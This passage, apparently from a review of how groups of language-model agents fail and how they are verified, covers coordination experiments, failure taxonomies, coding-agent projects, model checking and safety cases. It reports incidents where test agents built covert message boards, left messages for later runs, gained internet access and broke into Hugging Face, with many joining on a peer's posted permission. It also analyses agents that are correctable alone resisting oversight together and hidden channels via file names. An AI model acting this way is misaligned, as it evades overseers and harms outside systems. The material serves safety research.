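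### Why one study finds robustness and the other fragility

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Dochkina removed or replaced agents and measured whether the group recovered. Anthropic's agents mostly failed while all of them were present and working. A group that recovers from losing a member can still fail in other ways, such as by flooding a queue.

The tasks also differed in ways that explain much of the rest:

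| Experiment | Must the agents' work fit together? | Do they compete for a limited resource? | Are their goals compatible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dochkina's written tasks | Loosely, in one text | No | Yes | Good, except on the hardest tasks |
| Search for flaws | No | No | Yes | About as efficient as independent agents in the same code |
| Fantasy game | Yes, as one program | No | Yes | Poor games, and many unmerged changes with older models |
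| Job queue | No | Yes | Only if they take turns | 117 jobs accepted from 2.4 million requests |
| Converting a program | Yes | Yes, one program | No | Sabotage, then a truce or a forced end with most models |

Anthropic's search for flaws is the closest match to Dochkina's conditions, and self-organisation worked there too, so the tasks explain the results better than the models or the researchers do. Kim and colleagues likewise found that teams did better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others, and that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task.

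Dochkina's harder tasks included steps that depended on each other, so dependence alone does not make self-organisation fail. Working in a fixed order let each agent adapt to what came before. The output was also text, and a judge can give good marks to a plan whose parts do not quite agree, whereas a program with mismatched parts may not run.

No experiment has varied dependence, shared resources and conflicting goals while keeping the agents the same. The evidence is strongest for dependence, because Mediratta and colleagues changed the order of work while holding the requests and the model fixed. The evidence on shared resources and conflicting goals comes mainly from simulations and Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the most striking queue figure comes from a single run. The online shop could reasonably let its five agents organise themselves while they look for separate bugs.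 Once two of them need to change the payment code, they should take turns, and the shop's owner should settle conflicting requests before the agents start.

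## Observations of agent groups in real use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the task, the fault or both. Groups of agents also fail in real use, and records of those failures can show that a problem occurs outside designed experiments. They rarely show how often it occurs, because people publish the striking cases and nobody counts the uneventful ones. They are also weak evidence about causes. If the owner of the online shop changes the language model and the team's structure in the same week, and the fixes get better, the records won't show which change helped.

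### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined traces (execution records) from seven published multi-agent systems. The systems worked on benchmark tasks, which is not quite real use, but the researchers injected no faults. Experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of failures and sorted the failures they found into 14 types. After several rounds of refining the definitions, the experts' agreement reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model then applied the same definitions to more traces, 1,642 in the expanded version of the paper.

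The table gives each type's share of all failures found, in the first analysis and in the expanded one. One trace can contain several failures.

| Category | What the agents did | About 200 traces | 1,642 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ignored a requirement of the task | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| | Ignored their assigned role | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| | Repeated steps already done | 17.1% | 15.7% |
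| | Lost earlier parts of the conversation | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| | Did not recognise when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Coordination | Restarted the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| | Failed to ask for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| | Drifted away from the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Withheld information | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| | Ignored another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| | Acted against their own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
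| Verification | Stopped too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| | Checked nothing, or only part | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| | Checked incorrectly | 6.7% | 9.1% |

None of the 14 failure types is a crash, so a spare agent that takes over only when another stops responding would have prevented none of them. Withheld and ignored information together make up less than 3% of failures in either analysis, although one missing fact can ruin a whole task. Several of the most common types, such as repeating steps, can also happen to an agent working alone. Without comparable runs by single agents, the traces can't show how many of these failures came from working in a group.

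The mix varied between systems too. Agents in one system, AppWorld, often stopped too early, while those in another, OpenManus, tended to repeat themselves.

Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate on a small set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal raised it from 25.0% to 40.6%. Better design therefore helped with the same language model, but ChatDev still failed most of the tasks.

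### What later trace studies add

Some failures come from simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse running on a small model. Huang and colleagues also tested this system with faulty agents. AgentVerse begins by asking the model to list the team members in an exact format. Formatting errors, such as a list that departs from this format, accounted for 53% of its failures on a general knowledge test and 57% on mathematics problems. A stronger model, or software that accepts small variations, would probably prevent many of them.

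The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme that divides coordination failures more finely, into four kinds of faulty handover. In the shop, a data gap might leave the fixer without knowing which browser the customer used, and referential drift might lead it to take "the payment file" to mean a different file. Signal corruption might change a refund of 15.00 to 1500 during the handover, and a capability gap might arise if the job went to an agent without access to the payment system.

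*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three failures by groups of forecasting agents with Cemri and colleagues' failure types. One failure, in which the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates, matched no single type well. In another, a correct minority abandoned its view when the other agents criticized it. In the third, the later agents in a chain gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

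*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies breakdowns in multi-round discussions and suggests using the categories to detect trouble early. But it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. A behavior such as ignoring another agent may be just as common in successful discussions, in which case it would be of little use as a warning sign.

There is less evidence from paying users. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Cemri and colleagues' failure types mostly concern mistakes in a system's design, and cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in deployed systems, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Retrying helps an agent get past a temporary fault, but it is expensive when the fault is permanent.

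### Sixteen agents and a folder of locks

Developers' own accounts describe larger jobs than the benchmarks do. Carlini's compiler project, in which 16 agents shared a repository without an orchestrator, is one of the best documented. Carlini designed it so that work could continue after any agent's session ended. A loop then started a new session in a fresh software environment, with no memory of the last. The agents kept progress notes in the repository so that the next session could take over.

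The restart loop protected the project against ordinary interruptions, but the agents were able to stop it. One agent accidentally ran a command that shut down every program of a certain type, including its own loop, so it never restarted. A restart mechanism is safer outside the environment that the agent controls.

The agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests. Carlini added an option to run only a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its changes had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so the group still covered all the files.

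The team was not entirely self-organising, because Carlini gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* dates Carlini's post to 5 February 2026 and quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers. Lattner compared the result to "a competent textbook implementation". His review is an outside opinion of the compiler, but it doesn't show whether 16 agents were better than four.

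### How Cursor gave up on equals

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, also started with equal agents and ended with a hierarchy. Its best-known project was an attempt to build a web browser from scratch (Fortune, January 2026). Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

At first, the agents shared one file that listed which agent was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents did not release the lock when they finished, and others failed while holding it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what the company tried next and why it dropped each design.

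| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents with a locked file | Abandoned locks and long waits |
| Equal agents without locks, where an update failed if the file had changed | Less waiting, but agents still chose small, safe tasks and nobody took on the hard ones |
| A planner, an executor in charge, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not change quickly |
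| One executor that planned, supervised and checked | It had too many jobs, and sometimes did the work itself or declared success too early |
| An integrator that controlled quality and merged all changes | Hundreds of workers queued for one agent |

In the design that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, does it in its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested it. Workers don't talk to one another.

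Carlini mentions no similar trouble with locks, perhaps because each of his locks covered only one task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. Carlini's agents also had separate problems to pick from, at least until they reached Linux. The two accounts show that a shared file can be as much of a single point of failure as a lead agent, but they don't show that equal agents fail in general.

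The teams also centralised different things. Carlini let agents choose their own tasks, but their changes had to pass shared tests. Cursor centralised planning and loosened the checking. When it required every change to be error-free, one small mistake could stop the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's work. Lin found it better to accept a small, steady number of errors, which other agents soon fixed, and recommends a final clean-up before release. This works for a browser that nobody depends on yet. The shop could tolerate such errors in a draft, but not in the code that charges customers.

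In one run of Cursor's system, the agents reorganised the browser's code so thoroughly that most of it stopped working, but they got it working again within a few days. Recovering from this is better evidence of resilience than recovering from the loss of one worker would be, though it was only one run, and every agent was cooperating.

Neither company ran a controlled comparison. Cursor changed its models and instructions along with its structure, and Lin believes the instructions mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. Both companies also sell the kind of agent they describe. Teams this large are still unusual. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, published by The Decoder, cites a late 2025 study that found 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

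Cursor later compared a new version of its system with the old one on the same job, rebuilding a database program from its manual. In one pair of runs, the old system produced over 70,000 merge conflicts in two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. After four hours, the new system scored 73% to 85% on a hidden test, depending on the models used, and the old one scored 11% to 77%.

One problem the new version addressed was "split-brain" design, in which two planners unknowingly built the same thing in different ways. Planners now record their decisions in shared documents, and the code links back to those documents. A neutral agent resolves conflicts, which had been one of the integrator's jobs. Cursor also tried giving reviewers different information. One saw everything the worker had done, another saw only the result, and a third saw only the codebase. None caught every error alone,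 but together they were more reliable, as one would expect from the work on correlated failure. Cursor made all these changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

### A message board that came back

These teams were resilient in ways their developers wanted, but in July 2026 the resilience of a group of OpenAI's agents worked against the company. OpenAI was testing models on difficult cybersecurity tasks and intended the agents to work separately. Instead, many communicated through a shared store of software packages, got access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

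OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the communication to May, when an agent in training left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board. In early July, heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, removed the access agents had gained, and rebuilt the store, which also cleared the board. The tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a different way to leave messages in the store, and a new board was growing.

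The disruption the group recovered from was the operator's repair. Recovery did not require any member or message to survive the repair. The conditions that had produced the first board remained: agents with very hard tasks, a store they could all reach, and a model that had learned to look for help there. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the second board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. Clearing the board removed the messages but left the agents' tendencies unchanged, much as Dijkstra's rings recover from any starting state because every machine still has its rule.

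Impossible tasks seem to have been important. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that its models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced the behavior. OpenAI believes this grew out of teaching models to collaborate through an approved tool.

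Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the second board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one is a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

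The group soon developed a structure. As its computing budget ran low, the agent that started the board passed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and more budget left, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also agreed on signals for asking others to wait or stop, but they sometimes ignored the signals and got in each other's way.

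So the group could replace a leader, much like the robot swarms that replace a failed brain, but it may have coped less well with losing all its leaders at once. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity in the attack dropped. But the attack had also failed to produce the information the agents were looking for, which may explain some of the drop.

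The hundreds of agents did not judge independently. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop a transfer of private data. The agents on the board were not a random sample, because most had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

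The figures also do not give a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards turned off to measure what the models could do. In a later test, its usual product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and did not look into whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

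### Messages for the next run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case of coordination between separate runs in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them.

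This is stigmergy, coordination through marks in a shared environment, so ending one agent's run would not have been enough to undo what it had built. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

AISI found actions outside the test's limits in 10 of the 122 runs. This figure includes every kind of unsanctioned action, so it doesn't measure how often agents coordinated, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity by one agent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It concludes that the behaviour is possible but says it can't yet tell how likely it is under other conditions.

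### How far the incidents generalise

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation on 26 August 2026, draws four lessons from these two incidents and an earlier espionage campaign in which people divided the work among agents to get around safeguards. The first is that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, which a theorem about groups of correctable agents also supports. The second is that misbehaviour can be correlated, because agents influence each other or meet the same trigger in a shared environment. The message board is good evidence that agents influence each other, though Anderson notes that the agents that found it may already have been inclined to join.

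The third lesson is more speculative. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, and if operators keep breaking up unwanted groups, the most persistent and best hidden groups will remain. Anderson calls the evidence mixed, since the OpenAI agents pursued only the modest goal of passing their test. One cleared board is also not enough evidence to show selection between groups. The new board could have appeared because the same kind of model faced the same kind of task again.

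Anderson adds that monitoring was off during these tests, that the models had been set to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, and that many details were still unclear. OpenAI's reports, published the same day, clarify some of those details. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, but an internal team had seen agents using it in late May. OpenAI reports that responders noticed it again on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight.

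Training agents against one kind of failure may encourage another. Agents that learn to cooperate may obey any peer that gives them an order. Teaching them to resist their peers may lead them to fight over shared work, as some did in Anthropic's experiments. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which requires them to distinguish approved agents from unknown sources on a message board.

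## Assurance by proof and model checking

Experiments and incident records show what a group of agents did in particular runs, while a proof can cover every run that a description of the system allows, including sequences of events too rare to turn up in a test. Proving that each agent is safe on its own does not guarantee that the group is safe, even for simple properties. An agent that always releases its locks when it finishes a task causes no trouble alone, but two such agents can block each other forever. Similarly, agents that would each wait for a person's approval when working alone may stop waiting when they work side by side.

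### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

An AI agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that is unsure how much a human would value an action it is considering. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. It has reason to wait because the human knows the action's true value and can block it if it is harmful.

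Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when such an agent prefers to wait. If the action is worth u and switching off is worth 0, the human approves the action with probability

P(approve) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

Here β measures how error-prone the human is. A human with a β near zero almost always decides correctly, and one with a very large β might as well toss a coin. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

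|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The agent therefore waits when it is uncertain, but not when it is confident and its overseer is unreliable. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

The group version has two agents and one human. The agents choose simultaneously, without communicating. Everyone receives the same real payoff, but the agents can have different beliefs about it, and they know each other's beliefs. In the paper's example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The table shows the payoff each agent expects, listing the first agent's first.

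| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both are corrigible alone. But if the second agent waits, the first does better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), and once the first acts, the second also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). Both acting is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither agent would gain by switching alone), and both agents expect less from it than from both waiting.

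If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. When the second agent acts, the first considers how much its own campaign would add. This is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Under the formula, the agent would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16, so it is too confident to leave the decision to the manager. If β were below about 0.42, both agents would wait even when the other acted. The failure therefore occurs only if the agents consider the manager fairly unreliable.

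If the values of the two agents' actions add up, each action contributes the same amount whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together. But a small departure from addition is enough to break this. Suppose acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 waits when it is alone, but if the other agent acts, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, above the 0.5 limit for waiting.

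In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose cyber-defence agents face the same crisis and must each choose whether to wait or act. Each agent should do what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria, though both waiting is better. Such a group may behave well for years and then stop deferring to people because one agent's expectations changed.

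The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Its agents calculate expected values exactly, choose once and never revise their beliefs. Language-model agents may not reason this way, and communication could help them agree to wait. But the result means that a developer who has shown that each agent defers to its overseer also needs to know how the agents' actions combine.

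### Searching every state

Model checking examines the whole group at once. The designer describes the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, then specifies a property that every state should have. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible move until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state without the property, it returns the moves that led there, called a counterexample.

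Suppose the online shop's fixer and tester both need the code repository and the test server, each of which has a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The fixer locks the repository and then the server, while the tester locks them in the opposite order. Each agent releases both locks when it finishes. The property to check is that at least one agent can always make a move.

| State | Fixer holds | Tester holds | Possible next states |
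|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Repository | Nothing | 4 or 6 |
| 3 | Nothing | Server | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | Both | Nothing | 1 |
| 5 | Nothing | Both | 1 |
| 6 | Repository | Server | None |

State 6 is a deadlock, because each agent holds one lock and waits for the other's. The checker reports the path 1, 2, 6, in which the fixer takes the repository lock and then the tester takes the server lock. If agents normally take their second lock a moment after the first, hundreds of tests might pass without triggering the deadlock.

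The fix is to make both agents take the repository first. State 6 is then unreachable, because an agent without the repository never holds the server. The checker finds five states, each with a possible next move.

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every bug gets a fix. The repaired protocol does not guarantee this, since the fixer could take both locks first every time while the tester waits.

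### Swarms, knowledge and any number of agents

Researchers applied model checking to robot swarms and other multi-agent systems well before language-model agents existed. One variant, probabilistic model checking, gives each move a probability and calculates how likely the system is to reach a given state. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each moves forward with probability 1/2 at every step. They get past each other when exactly one moves, so their chance of still being stuck after ten steps is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An ordinary model checker would show that they might block each other forever, and a probabilistic one, such as the widely used PRISM, would also calculate that the probability of this is zero. To apply this method to language models, researchers would have to measure the probabilities, which could change with a new prompt or model.

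MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems developed at Imperial College London, can also check what agents know and what groups of them can bring about. In MCMAS, an agent knows something if it is true in every reachable state that the agent cannot tell apart from the current one. The shop's owner could check that whenever the reviewer approves a fix, it knows that the tests have passed. The check fails if the reviewer can approve a fix in a state that it cannot tell apart from a reachable state with a failed test. MCMAS saves memory by representing large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state.

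Verifying a system with five agents does not automatically verify it with six. No algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether a property holds for every number of agents. For some restricted types of system, though, researchers have proved that there is a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot introduce a new violation.

A short argument is sometimes enough to rule out deadlock. Suppose any number of agents take any number of locks, always in alphabetical order. The agent holding the alphabetically last lock in use can always continue, because any further lock it needs comes later in the alphabet and is therefore free. So the agents never deadlock, as long as none of them stops for good while holding a lock.

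Such arguments matter because the number of states grows so quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be in s states, n agents can have up to sⁿ combined states, and messages in transit add more. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of reachable states for agents that share a codebase, with as many locks as agents. Three agents had 525, five had about 33,000 and seven had 2.1 million. Each extra agent multiplied the total by about eight. At that rate, 20 agents would have around 10¹⁸.

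### Treating the model as a free choice

Nobody can list the states of a language model in this way, so the designer treats each of the model's decisions as a free choice between the options the protocol allows. If the reviewer can approve a fix or send it back, the checker follows both branches, however unlikely one is. The result then holds for any model that keeps to the protocol.

This approach also accounts for correlated failure. A calculation about majority voting may assume that agents err independently, but a model checker includes the runs in which every agent makes the same bad choice at the same moment. However, the proof does not show whether a choice is good, and a reviewer that approves every fix without reading it still satisfies the protocol.

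### Repairing protocols from counterexamples

Xia and colleagues use a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the protocol and a model checker to find mistakes in it. Claude reads a description of the task and lists the agents, locks and channels, and the types of message each channel can carry. It then writes each agent's steps. Software translates these into TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and the model checker, TLC, searches the protocol's states. If TLC finds a violation, Claude gets the counterexample and revises the steps.

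The team tested this on 48 tasks it had designed, with three to seven agents each. On the first attempt, 30 protocols passed, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only four of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after at most four repairs each. Of the 29 repairs, 20 were for deadlocks. Every protocol that used only locks passed the first time, typically by acquiring locks in alphabetical order, so the difficulty came from the messages.

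In one task, four researchers wrote a survey with the help of a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. The model checker TLC found a deadlock 97 steps into a run. The analyst stopped after answering each researcher's first request. The reviewer then asked one researcher for changes, and that researcher sent the analyst a new request, which went unread. This left the researcher waiting for the analyst, the reviewer waiting for the researcher, and the editor waiting for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

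The researchers then ran the tasks in simulation with a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and compared four ways of coordinating the agents. They injected one or two faults into some runs.

| Coordination | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs ending in deadlock or an endless loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, plus a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
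| Checked protocol in the prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator, the most centralised arrangement, had the fewest deadlocks but met all objectives in under half of its runs. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. The monitor let the agents make their own decisions and rejected only the use of locks, channels or message types that the protocol did not list.

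In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, the researchers isolated the effect of checking by using the monitor with a protocol that had failed the check and with one that had passed it. Deadlocks and endless loops occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed protocol and 14.1% with the one that passed. Some remained because the monitor does not enforce the order of steps, and agents sometimes departed from their instructions. The proof covers only the protocol that TLC searched, with queued messages normally limited to three per channel. When a search took too long, some repairs simplified the protocol so much that it left out things the task required.

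### Excluding deadlock by construction

Another approach is to use a language in which a designer cannot write a deadlock. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) starts from a standard type of diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. The designer writes one workflow for the whole group, and software derives a separate program for each agent. Each message appears once in the workflow, so every send has a matching receive.

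Decisions are harder to handle. Suppose the fixer decides whether a fix needs review, and a release agent has to wait for the verdict only if there is a review. If the release agent doesn't know what the fixer decided, it may process the fix too early or wait for a verdict that will never come. Bollig and colleagues' language therefore gives every decision an owner, and the software adds messages that tell the other affected agents which branch the owner chose.

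Bollig and colleagues prove that any partial run of the programs generated from a valid workflow can continue to a complete one, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof treats language models, tools and people as black boxes that return a value of the right type. Because it covers every valid workflow, nobody has to search the states of a particular one, however many there are. But it assumes that every loop ends and every call returns an answer, so an agent that crashes permanently can still leave the others waiting. The designer also has to fix the coordination in advance, so the agents run separately but do not organise themselves.

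A language model can write the workflow too. In a small test, six models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents, and each model had five attempts at each of two versions. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first try all ten times, and all ten ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. In one version, part of the expression divided by zero, and the instructions required the whole result to be 0 in that case. The faulty workflows were free of deadlock, but they set only that part to 0 and returned −10.

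### Information that changes while an agent is thinking

Agents can also interfere with each other through shared data without deadlocking. In an example from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th, although no component has malfunctioned.

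Khan defines stale generation as an error in which one agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits work based on the old value. Khan also defines three related errors: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call, relies on work that the system has since cancelled, or has its actions take effect in the wrong order. For stale generation, the detector provably reports every recorded run that meets the definition and no others.

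An agent can prevent stale generation in two standard ways. It can lock the data before reading it, or it can check before committing that nothing it read has changed, and start again if something has. In tests with GPT-4o on three kinds of task, stale generation occurred in 100%, 33% and 0% of unprotected sessions. Locking eliminated it, but checking before committing left it in 3% of sessions on one task, because the version tested skipped the check when an agent had read data but written nothing. These rates depend on how Khan designed the tasks and don't measure how common the error is in practice.

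Locking more than doubled the cost in the worst case, while checking added about 8% to the number of tokens in the one task where a difference was measurable. When agents competed more heavily for the same data, each restart required roughly one extra answer from the model. Restarting takes little extra work only if the agent has not yet done anything irreversible, such as sending a payment.

Stale generation may be rare in real systems. Khan ran the detector on 600 of the execution traces that Cemri and colleagues had collected and found no cases, mainly because few of those systems had agents reading and writing the same data. However, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace. Khan also reproduced a related bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

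An old value does not always affect the result. When Khan gave agents the updated information instead, a reviewer changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an editor that wrote its own text changed nothing in 100 cases. Outdated data therefore seems most dangerous when agents use it to check other agents' work.

### True proofs about incomplete models

A proof of coordination does not rule out false messages in the right format. If the protocol allows the tester to send "pass" or "fail", "pass" is a valid message even when the tests failed. The silent message faults that Zhou and colleagues injected could also go undetected if the damaged message still had a permitted form. A designer can model a lying agent by letting it send any permitted message at any time, but this adds states to the model. The proofs in *TraceFix* and by Bollig and colleagues instead assume that every agent follows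 its program.

Somebody also has to choose the right property to check. The shop's protocol could be free of deadlock and still release fixes before testing them, if nobody set the checker to rule that out. Language models are unreliable at translating such requirements into formal terms, and a checker given a mistranslated requirement can correctly prove the wrong property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

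Agents may also communicate through something that the model does not treat as a channel. OpenAI's agents did this when they turned a store of software packages into a message board. Anderson describes an agent that set up a hidden board using only file names. A model of the package store might include uploads and downloads but leave out file names, because they do not affect whether a download works. The proof would still hold for the model, but in the real system any text that one agent can write and another can read may carry a message.

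## Assurance by testing, monitoring and safety arguments

A proof covers only the system that its model describes, so a developer also needs evidence about the real system. A safety case combines proof and evidence. It makes a claim about the system, argues for it, and supports each step of the argument with evidence.

For the online shop, the claim might be that the five agents will never release a change that charges a customer twice. The argument could be that every change goes through one release program, that this program runs the payment tests first, that the tests would catch a double charge, and that no agent can edit the tests. Model checking could support the first two steps, a record of the tests catching planted bugs could support the third, and the repository's permission settings could support the fourth. If nobody has checked those settings, the claim is unsupported even if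 the tests are good.

### Specifying what a group should do

A safety claim is harder to write when it concerns a group's behaviour, because that behaviour cannot be found in any single agent. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Several robots could each stop for a good reason, such as avoiding a collision, and together block a fire exit.

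Language-model agents are also hard to specify because, according to *FLARE* (2026), developers scatter the description of what each agent should do across prompts, code comments and configuration files, leaving testers no single specification to test against.

AERoS is a six-stage process that starts from the swarm as a whole. In the first stage, engineers identify hazards such as blocked paths, and describe the environment, the robots' sensors and what each robot can learn from its neighbours. In the second stage, they turn the hazards into measurable requirements. These are some of the examples for the cloakroom:

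| Requirement | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions faster than 0.5 metres per second | Fewer than 1 a day | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Robots standing still outside the delivery site | Fewer than 10% | Less than a 10% increase when half the wheel motors fail in half the robots |
| Approaches within 2 metres of a person, per 1,000 seconds | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 20 |

The last column defines graceful degradation, or how much worse the swarm may perform when parts of it fail. Some of the limits would be very hard to test. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in high-speed collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally had one such collision every two days, the limit would allow less than one extra collision in 2,000 days.

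The third stage defines what the tests must include, such as sloping floors and every type of fault, and what counts as success. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone. In the fourth stage, engineers choose rules for the individual robots and test whether the swarm does its job.

In the fifth stage, engineers check the swarm against each safety requirement, using a method suited to it. Faulty wheels are easier to test physically or in simulation than to model mathematically, while a probabilistic model is suited to working out how long robots stand still. In the sixth stage, engineers install the swarm, list how reality may differ from the tests, and test again with a way to shut down every robot at once.

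The arguments produced at each stage together form the safety case. Engineers return to an earlier stage when they find a problem. The paper uses the cloakroom to explore the process but leaves a full worked example to future work.

### Five robots and a fire exit

In a follow-up, Abeywickrama and colleagues tested a small version of the cloakroom, in which five robots had 200 seconds to find three carriers and take them to a deposit area. No robot could enter a red zone by the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter the amber zone around it.

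The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one, which modelled friction and collisions and used the same code as the real robots. They used data from both to build probabilistic models, which they checked with PRISM. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots and tracked them with external cameras.

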